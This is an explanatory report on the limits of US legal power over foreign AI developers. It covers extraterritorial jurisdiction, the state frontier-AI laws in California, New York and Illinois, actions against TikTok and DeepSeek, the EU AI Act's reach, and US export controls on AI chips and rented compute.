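# How far the United States can regulate AI beyond its borders, and what international measures can add

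## Where does a country's power to regulate AI stop?

Companies, universities and armed forces in many countries build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and no single government makes the rules for all of them. The United States comes closest to being able to. Its companies design most of the chips that AI runs on. It also has 72% of the processing power (compute) that has gone into AI worldwide since 2022, compared with about 10% in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from the research group Epoch AI. But American statutes mostly bind people in the United States, and a developer in Hangzhou or Paris can ignore most of them. How far the United States can regulate that developer depends partly on law and partly on who holds the things an AI system needs and whether anyone can stop them at a border.

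### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers divide a state's power over people and events, called its jurisdiction, into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for particular people or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance by arrest, seizure or inspection. The third kind is courts' authority to decide cases. International law gives states much more freedom to make rules than to enforce them.

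Customary international law lets a state make rules about anything with which it has a "genuine connection" (Transnational Litigation Blog, *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*), and it recognises six kinds of connection. Most of the existing laws in the table come from that primer, and the AI cases are invented.

| Basis | American law that already rests on it | An AI case it could cover |
|---|---|---|
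| Territory | Ordinary domestic law | A safety rule for a model that a company trains in Texas |
| Effects at home | Antitrust law, against foreign cartels that hurt American markets | A chatbot company abroad whose service does substantial harm to users in Ohio |
| Nationality | The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, against bribery by Americans abroad | An American engineer who helps a foreign laboratory train a forbidden model |
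| Nationality of the victim (passive personality) | The ban on killing Americans overseas | A foreign group that kills American tourists with an AI-guided drone |
| Protection of the state (protective principle) | Laws against counterfeiting and espionage | Foreigners abroad who use AI agents to steal Pentagon files |
| Universal crimes | Laws against piracy, slavery, genocide and torture | A commander anywhere who uses targeting software to carry out a genocide |

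These categories are less clear-cut than a table suggests. *Extraterritoriality*, an encyclopedia entry (Kamminga, 2020), notes that a rule is not automatically lawful because it fits one of them. The protective principle lets a state regulate foreigners' conduct abroad when it is directed against the state's security. Nobody contests this principle, but its conditions are ill-defined. States also disagree about what counts as an effect, and they tend to pick whichever basis suits them. The United States favours the effects principle because it generally supports American commercial policy, and objects to universal jurisdiction because foreign courts could use it to try American officials and soldiers. The European Union has applied the effects principle to Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google in antitrust cases. Lawyers dispute whether American rules on AI chips fit any of the six categories.

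A model that an American company trains in Ireland and sells in Brazil can fall under American, Irish and Brazilian rules at once, and international law, including custom, does not settle whose rules take priority.

Enforcement is subject to a different principle, which the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in 1927 in the *Lotus*, still the leading case. A state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" without a rule permitting it. Kamminga calls this uncontroversial. The case arose after a French steamer and a Turkish one collided on the high seas and Turkish nationals died. The court allowed Turkey to try the French officer on watch, and Turkey was able to do so because his ship had gone on to Istanbul.

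An FBI agent, or an inspector who wants to look inside a foreign data centre, needs the host government's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023) lists obstacles that can remain even when the host is friendly. Older extradition treaties may require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, or exempt a country's own nationals. The report treats the scarcity of recent cases as a sign that the obstacles may have become too great, although prosecutors may also have had other priorities. Whether the defendants had been caught mattered in *United States v. Bowman* (1922), which concerned a fraud on the American government in Brazil. The Supreme Court let the charges stand against three Americans found in New York. The fourth defendant, a British subject, had not been caught, and the Court saw no need to decide whether American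 courts could punish him until he was.

An American rule about conduct abroad has force roughly in proportion to what the foreign party has in the United States or wants from it, such as customers, bank deposits, a supply of chips, a visa or even a connecting flight.

### What American courts assume

The main legal limits on how far federal statutes reach come from American courts, which presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. This is called the presumption against extraterritoriality. In 1991 the Supreme Court relied on it to hold that the federal ban on job discrimination did not protect an American working for an American oil company in Saudi Arabia. Congress amended the law the same year to cover citizens employed abroad.

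The modern version dates from *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), in which foreign investors sued an Australian bank in New York for fraud over shares they had bought on a foreign exchange. The Court ruled against them, writing, "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none." Congress again responded, this time within a month, with language meant to restore the government's own power to bring such cases.

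Courts now apply the presumption in two steps. They first look for a clear indication that Congress meant the provision to reach abroad, which can come from the text or from context. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court found that the criminal part of the federal racketeering statute applies abroad to the extent that the underlying crimes do, because some of those crimes expressly cover conduct overseas. If a court finds no such indication, it asks what the provision's "focus" is and whether the events relevant to that focus happened in the United States. In *Morrison* the focus was the purchase or sale of securities, so the Court considered where the trade took place rather than where the deception did.

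*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) made the second step harder to satisfy. A jury had awarded about $96 million to Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, after a former distributor put Hetronic's trademarks on its own products, according to Justia's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc* (2023). The Supreme Court vacated the award, which covered the distributor's sales abroad. By five votes to four, the justices required the relevant conduct itself to take place in the United States, as Transnational Litigation Blog explains, so harm to an American company was not enough.

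How far a federal AI law reaches abroad depends heavily on which activity it regulates. A law that only banned training a model above a certain size without a licence would probably stop at the border, so a laboratory in Shenzhen could train one without breaking it. A law against offering an unlicensed model to customers in the United States would apply to the same laboratory if it made such an offer, because the offer happens on American territory. The wire fraud statute already works this way. It has no express foreign reach, but courts apply it to messages that pass over wires in the United States even when the sender is overseas, according to the Congressional Research Service. It therefore covers a gang abroad that sends AI-written scam emails to Americans.

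Congress could go further and write a rule for AI developers everywhere. Courts would mostly defer to it, because although they read unclear statutes so as to avoid breaching international law, they follow a clear statute even when it conflicts with that law. The Constitution might still protect some defendants. Punishing a foreigner for something that was lawful where he did it raises a due process problem, since he may have had no notice that the American rule applied to him. State legislatures also regulate AI, but their statutes are read under each state's own rules of interpretation, and only some states have adopted a similar presumption.

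### What an AI system needs, and where it comes from

Training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, done on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. It produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, with more than 60% of it from Nvidia.

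Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* divides an AI chip into the logic that does the calculating, the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data, and the packaging that joins them. Few companies can supply any of these at the standard AI needs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging, while only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. Further up the supply chain, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Buyers cannot easily make suppliers compete for their orders. In February 2026, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) expected Nvidia to buy the next generation of HBM from all three makers, partly because none could meet the demand alone.

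Micron is the only American firm on that list. The United States can influence the others through the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments, or through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

China is trying to build its own version of each link, with uneven results. No Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), although the memory maker CXMT reportedly had an early production run under way and Huawei was shipping HBM from a source it would not name. EUV looks further off. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a prototype that the start-up Langdao Silex showed in Shanghai without switching it on. The company says it produces just over 15 watts. Early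 machines in one ASML series had sources of 125 to 150 watts, still far too little for mass production. Langdao expects to need three to five more years, and a light source is only one part of the machine. Jo's October report, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026), reached a similar view. China has got further with the older deep ultraviolet machines. In July 2026 The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported, from one source, that mass production had begun.

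The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. But the number of sites is a poor guide to their size. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Ownership is even more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most leading AI developers rent their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

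There is thinner evidence on where skilled people are. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, cites figures from *The Economist* that put China and the United States ahead of other countries in top AI researchers.

Some of these inputs are much easier to stop than others. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, which makes it very hard to smuggle. Chips are small and valuable, and smugglers do get some through, but they still have to move each one across a border. A data centre stays in one place, but customers can use it from abroad, and the operator can close a customer's account if it knows who the customer is. A government can keep researchers out by denying them visas, but it has much less control over the knowledge they take home.

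Model weights are the hardest part of AI for a country to regulate. A company can guard weights that it keeps on its own servers. Once it publishes them or someone steals them, copying them costs almost nothing, and every copy works as well as the original.

### One developer abroad

Suppose a start-up in Brazil wants a model that reads medical scans. It rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, downloads an American company's open-weight model (one whose weights are public), and trains it further on Brazilian hospital records.

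Before the data centre's chips were exported to Malaysia, the US government could have required an export licence and set conditions on their use. Now that the chips are installed, American officials may not seize them without Malaysia's agreement. The government's remaining threat is to refuse the operator its next shipment, which is serious because the hardware quickly becomes outdated.

If the data centre belongs to an American cloud company, as the ownership figures make fairly likely, Washington can also regulate that company as a US national and order it to drop the customer. If the owner is Malaysian, Washington can only put pressure on its chip supply. According to Epoch AI, the rules still generally allowed even Chinese customers to rent cloud compute outside China in April 2026. The Commerce Department tightened those rules in November.

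American law could have reached the model's publisher before release, but the US government cannot recall the copy that has since been downloaded in Brazil. If a Chinese company had published the weights, there would have been no American publisher to regulate.

That leaves the start-up itself. Any Americans on its staff remain subject to American law because of their nationality. If it sells to hospitals in Ohio, it has to follow the rules for selling there. If its founders used the model to break into an American agency's network, the protective principle would allow the United States to indict them, but Brazil's constitution forbids the extradition of native-born citizens, so they would be safe from extradition as long as they stayed in Brazil. A start-up with no American staff, customers or money has only the rented Nvidia chips to lose. It could replace them with Huawei chips, although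 Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

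## Which foreign AI companies can American law reach through the American market?

The United States can regulate what an AI laboratory in Hangzhou sells to Americans, even if it cannot inspect the laboratory. Foreign car makers build to American safety standards because they want American buyers, and a legislature can set the same kind of condition for AI. Such a condition has little effect unless somebody can keep the product out when the company refuses to comply.

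The federal government has set few such conditions for AI safety. It relies heavily on voluntary commitments, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies, all American, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). The binding rules on safety reporting come from three states.

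### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to "frontier" models, which all three define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. None of the laws exempts foreign companies, but each defines a developer's connection to the state differently.

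The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to any "person" who has trained a frontier model, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that it has no specific language about activity in California. California courts apply a presumption against extraterritorial reach like the federal one, so they would probably look for something that happened in the state. The release of the model could be enough, because a developer's duty to publish a report begins when it makes the model available to others. Alibaba would then have to publish a report if it offered a large enough model to users in San Francisco, but not if it offered the model only in China.

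New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The word "operating" could extend the Act to foreign developers that sell nothing in the state. If a Manhattan bank downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers, the model is operating in New York, and its developer may have duties there. No court has tested this, since the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that the clause could also help the Act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade beyond their borders.

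SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, mixes the two approaches, at least in the version the state Senate passed. Its main duties have no geographical limit. A separate clause requires a large developer to have a disclosure statement on file if it trains, releases or runs a frontier model even partly in Illinois. Illinois courts have applied state statutes only to events that occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, so a French company could argue that the main duties do not apply because it trained its model and assessed the risks in Paris. It would have a much weaker argument against the filing duty, which expressly covers partial activity.

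| Law | Would it bind a Chinese or European developer whose model people use in the state? | Maximum civil penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably, if the developer offers the model to Californians | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, and possibly even if a New Yorker only downloads the model | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones, and $1,000 a day for failing to file |
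| Illinois SB 315, with filing from January 2027 and audits from 2028 | Yes for the filing duty, arguably for the rest | The same as New York |

These answers all apply only if the model and the company are large enough. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the laws reach "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world", because they cover any developer whose models are accessible in the three states. That is about right on geography, but the firm also counted only a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations in July 2026. A strong model trained with less compute is outside all three laws, however many Americans use it.

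An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have caught some of those models. According to DLA Piper, it covered models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) if the compute cost more than $5 million. Legislators dropped that clause, probably the one most likely to affect Chinese developers, from the final version. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

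The civil penalties in all three laws apply only to developers above the $500 million threshold. A smaller foreign laboratory that trained a frontier model would still have to publish a report, but it would face no penalty under these laws for failing to do so, though an attorney general might find another statute to use.

### Suing a company abroad

If a large Chinese developer offered a frontier model in New York and never filed anything, the state's attorney general could sue. But an American court has power over a foreign defendant only if the defendant has deliberately dealt with the place where the court sits. Selling subscriptions to New Yorkers would normally be enough. Posting a model file that someone in New York downloads is a much weaker connection. The Manhattan bank's use of a model could therefore bring its developer under the RAISE Act without giving a New York court power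 over the developer.

The state would then have to deliver the court papers. If the company has an American subsidiary, the state may be able to serve the papers there. Otherwise it has to send them to China under the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty that routes them through a central authority in each country. China objects to service by post, and it may refuse a request that it considers a threat to its sovereignty or security. The RAISE Act helps little, because it requires large developers to give the state three contacts for inquiries but not to appoint an agent who can accept a lawsuit. A company that ignored the filing duty would not have named any contacts.

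If the defendant does not appear in court, the court can rule against it by default, and the state can collect from the company's American assets, such as a bank account or money that American customers owe it. The state is unlikely to collect anywhere else, because courts commonly refuse to enforce another country's penalties. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would have reason to pay and could easily afford a fine of a few million dollars. A start-up with no American office or accounts could ignore the judgment as long as it never opened any.

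In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American company, to stop foreigners from using its newest model. It gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer (2026), and Anthropic complied. To get a similar result with a foreign product, the government usually has to order Americans to stop carrying or buying it.

### Keeping foreign technology out

Congress used American companies to reach TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. A 2024 law prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting the app unless ByteDance sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. Apple, Google and Oracle could not ignore such penalties, and the government did not need to collect anything from ByteDance. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*. It accepted the government's concern that China could obtain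 data on some 170 million American users, but emphasised that the ruling was narrow. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times. In January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20% took over the American app.

The same law lets the president designate other apps that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea controls, but it was written for social media. It covers only apps that have more than a million monthly users and let them share content with one another. A chatbot that each user talks to alone may not qualify, so Congress would probably need a new statute to treat DeepSeek's app as it treated TikTok. The ruling suggests that courts could uphold such a statute if it were justified by the app's data collection. A ban justified by the content of a model's answers would be harder to defend under the First Amendment.

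Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department has a broader power over foreign information and communications technology. It can prohibit transactions that pose an undue risk to national security if they involve products from companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or directs. In June 2024 it used this power to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans, including individuals. In January 2025 it issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Using the power against a published AI model would be legally riskier. The order rests on an emergency-powers statute that exempts "information or informational materials", and federal courts relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. A user of Chinese models could argue that published model weights are also informational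 material.

Neither power covers an ordinary European company. Mistral, for example, is outside both unless one of the listed adversaries comes to control it.

The main federal action against a Chinese AI model so far is narrower than either power allows. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order that requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The DHS secretary had signed it on July 24, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of a 2017 directive against Kaspersky. The Act also reaches European firms. The first order published under it, in September 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from purchases by the intelligence agencies, according to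 PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*.

According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), DHS justified the DeepSeek order partly by warning that what federal employees type into the app could end up in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. That concern applies mainly to the service DeepSeek runs itself, but the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, including any that an American vendor runs on its own servers. DHS's other argument, that the models themselves may contain malware or security flaws, fits those products better. Agencies may struggle to find all of these products, since a vendor's software may use DeepSeek without carrying its name.

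The order does not restrict private use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). According to the rule in the Federal Register, orders under the 2018 Act bind buyers outside the federal government only if they are federal contractors or subcontractors. Texas, New York and Virginia similarly restricted DeepSeek on government devices in early 2025, and one state's executive order also covered anyone using its wireless networks (Inside Global Tech, 2025, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*). A government needs little legal authority for these restrictions because it is mostly deciding what to buy and what to allow on its own equipment.

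Parts of the administration have wanted to go further. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). An interagency committee recommended listing DeepSeek, but the White House held back before Trump's visit to China, according to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*. The idea returned in July 2026 after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that no developer of Chinese open-weight models had been listed over distillation by mid-October.

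Adding these laboratories to the Entity List would restrict what Americans send them, but not what Americans receive from them, such as a downloaded model. A listing would deprive Moonshot of American chips, software and cloud services, and could make it risky for American customers to send it technical data. It would not by itself make a downloaded Moonshot model illegal to use, although Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access to the laboratories without a licence.

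### Does a large market export its rules?

The European Union has gone further than any American state in regulating AI companies abroad. Article 2 of its AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and professional users outside the EU when the output of their AI system is used inside it. According to a guide from Agent Liability (2026), a British company that sells hiring software only to British clients is covered if the software ranks candidates who then apply to a client's EU subsidiary, and the subsidiary relies on the ranking. The guide advises companies to assume that the Act applies unless they can show a clear break between their output and the EU. The Act's preamble is slightly narrower, referring to output that is "intended to be used" in the EU.

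None of the three state laws follows a model's output in this way. The EU also requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators a contact there, and its fines can be a percentage of worldwide turnover. But it has trouble collecting fines from companies with no presence in Europe. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, between €20 million and €30.5 million. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine in 2024, it said the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's behaviour. Agent Liability describes exclusion from the market as a more immediate threat than a fine, but Clearview was not selling to European customers.

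Companies that do want the American market sometimes apply its rules everywhere, because one version of a product costs less than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and there is some evidence of an American equivalent in AI. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a safety framework designed to match the laws of all three states, according to Crowell & Moring. But OpenAI is an American company, and it can write one safety framework and post it for the whole world. It is much less clear that state laws have changed what developers in China or Europe do.

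Online services are also easy to divide by country. In 2024 Meta's licence for some of its Llama models withheld them from people and companies based in the EU, so Meta could keep offering them elsewhere without adapting to European rules. In early 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. But when South Korea's privacy regulator objected to its app in February, a few weeks later, DeepSeek suspended new downloads there and resumed them in April after revising its privacy policy. South Korea got changes to a service that DeepSeek wanted to keep offering, but neither regulator was trying to change how DeepSeek trained its models.

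Access to the American market gives the United States even less influence over developers that offer their models as free downloads. A subscription service loses revenue every month it is shut out of that market, but a developer that gives its model away earns nothing directly from the download, and users don't need the company once they have saved the file. Some influence remains because Chinese laboratories also sell access to models they publish, but a user cut off from the paid service can run the free copy or rent it from another host. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by mid-2026, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

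Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* therefore judged an American ban nearly impossible to enforce, and an opinion column in Semafor called the attempt futile. That is convincing for individuals, who can keep a copy on a laptop, but less so for banks, hospitals and cloud companies, which have auditors and a lot to lose, and would mostly obey. A ban could considerably reduce the use of Chinese models in American business. But it would restrict Americans, and the developer in Hangzhou could keep training and publishing models as before.

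## How do US export controls follow AI chips into other countries?

The developer in Hangzhou still needs chips to train its next model, and US rules cover most of the best ones, including chips that have never been in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a third company may build them into servers in Malaysia. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can apply at each step. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

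### Which goods the regulations cover

BIS can regulate any item that is "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this includes everything in the United States, even goods only passing through, and everything of American origin, wherever it is. It also includes foreign goods that contain more than a certain share of controlled American parts, and some foreign goods made using American technology. Published information and software are mostly exempt.

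A foreign product usually comes under the rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of a few countries such as Iran. A German laboratory instrument worth $100,000 with $20,000 of controlled American parts would therefore normally be outside BIS's power if sent to China, but not if sent to Iran. For some goods there is no minimum share. A single American chip is enough to bring certain chipmaking machines bound for China under the rules, although BIS exempts shipments from some allies, including the Netherlands and Japan.

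Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A pencil made in the United States is subject to the EAR, for example, but can be sent almost anywhere without a licence. The rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within one foreign country. A Malaysian company could therefore need the US government's permission to sell a server subject to the EAR to another company in Malaysia.

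Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, sent machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and they were then re-exported to a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS usually refuses licences for companies on that list, and Applied Materials never applied for one. In February 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

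For years a listed company could get around the Entity List by buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. BIS tried to stop this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. If a listed Chinese chipmaker owned 60% of a trading company in Vietnam, the trading company would face the same restrictions. BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, and scheduled it to return a year later, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). In mid-November 2026, BIS's news page had no notice of a return or an extension, but it had no notice of the original suspension either, so it is hard to tell from the page whether the rule returned.

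### The Foreign Direct Product Rule

The Foreign Direct Product Rule can cover a foreign product that contains no American parts. The rule has several versions, each with similar tests for what the product is, what was used to make it, and who receives it, and a product must meet all three. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* traces how BIS has adapted the rule since it first aimed a version at one company, Huawei. BIS announced two versions for Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022.

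| Version | What the product is | What made it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and some others on the Entity List | Anything, including ordinary goods | Certain American technology or software, or essential equipment derived from it | A marked company, directly or through a product it makes, buys or orders |
| Russia and Belarus | Most goods on the American control list, and some others | Much the same, with a wider list of technology | Anyone in Russia or Belarus |
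| Advanced computing | AI chips above set performance levels, and servers that contain them | Much the same | Anyone, anywhere |

Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, broke the Huawei version of the rule. It used laser-based machines to inspect disk surfaces at factories abroad, including in Singapore. The machines were there lawfully, and Seagate could sell the drives to nearly anyone. But the machines derived from American technology, and BIS treats equipment as essential to production even if it only tests the product, so the rule covered Seagate's sales to Huawei.

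In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to goods such as hard drives when Huawei was involved in the sale. Seagate's two main competitors stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate continued. By September 2021 it had sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth over $1.1 billion. Seagate argued that the drives were not a direct product of American equipment, so the EAR did not cover them. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million, still BIS's largest penalty, and accepted a suspended order that could have cut it off from American exports.

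The drives met the first test because the Huawei version of the rule covers ordinary goods, the second because of the inspection machines, and the third because Huawei was the customer. Seagate could have sold the same drives to Lenovo, another Chinese company, without a licence, unless it knew they would end up in a product for Huawei.

The US government could easily punish Seagate, which had offices and shareholders in the United States. Bosch, a German company, is a better test of how far the rule works abroad. Between 2020 and 2024 it sent Huawei about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence. It reported this to BIS itself, and in June 2026 it agreed to a penalty of half the goods' value. The case is good evidence that the rule can bind a European company with a large American business, but not evidence about companies that have no such business and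 do not come forward.

For AI chips, the first test is whether performance exceeds set limits. Nvidia's chips exceed them and are made with the help of American software and equipment, so they remain subject to the EAR after they are built into servers in Taiwan or Malaysia. In theory the rule can also cover Chinese chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" the regulations and told buyers to check that the supplier had the necessary authorisations. BIS would struggle to enforce this against a Chinese company that buys Huawei chips in China.

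### How the chip rules have changed since 2022

The current controls began on October 7, 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them. BIS set limits on how fast the chips could calculate and how fast they could exchange data with one another. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that calculated just as fast but had slower connections.

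BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping connection speed as a criterion and relying on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do in a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) puts the limit for the strictest controls at 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. BIS also extended its license requirements to 43 countries, to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Tolomia (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, reminding sellers that the rule on companies headquartered in China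 still applied.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the rules. Its total processing performance (TPP) was 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a milder set of controls began.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have gone much further. It required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, sorted countries into three tiers and controlled the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Close allies would have got chips easily, while most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could have. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

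The same administration had tightened controls a month earlier by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China. It reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to China, with 25% paid to the United States. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, which Nvidia could not sell there eight months earlier. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Its rule (Federal Register, 2026) required independent testing of the chips in the United States and limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number sold to American users.

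The Commerce Department approved 879,868 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), which cites records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released. The figure includes Nvidia and AMD chips, but the number that reached China may be much lower. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s there by November 2026.

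In July 2026 BIS also loosened controls on the United Arab Emirates, letting its government and some approved companies receive AI chips there without a licence. The administration made all of these changes through agency rules, letters and announcements, so a later administration could undo them just as quickly.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

These rules barely addressed remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips in somebody else's data centre. BIS had advised that a company selling computing power was not exporting anything, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought large numbers of American chips, and some rented them to Chinese customers.

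Under a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, anyone who sends advanced AI chips to another country needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or a parent company with headquarters, in Macau or in any of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. BIS decides on applications case by case.

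To see how many H100s this allows, divide the limit by the TPP of one chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore give these companies up to 757 H100s without the new rule applying. The number is smaller for newer chips. The calculations in the table come from The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
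| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

A cluster of 757 H100s is small by the standards of leading laboratories but still useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, in late 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 and the H100 calculate at the same speed, so 757 H100s could do that run in about five months. Training a model at the three state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take them about four years even at full speed (an H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision). The rule mainly makes it harder to train the largest models on rented chips.

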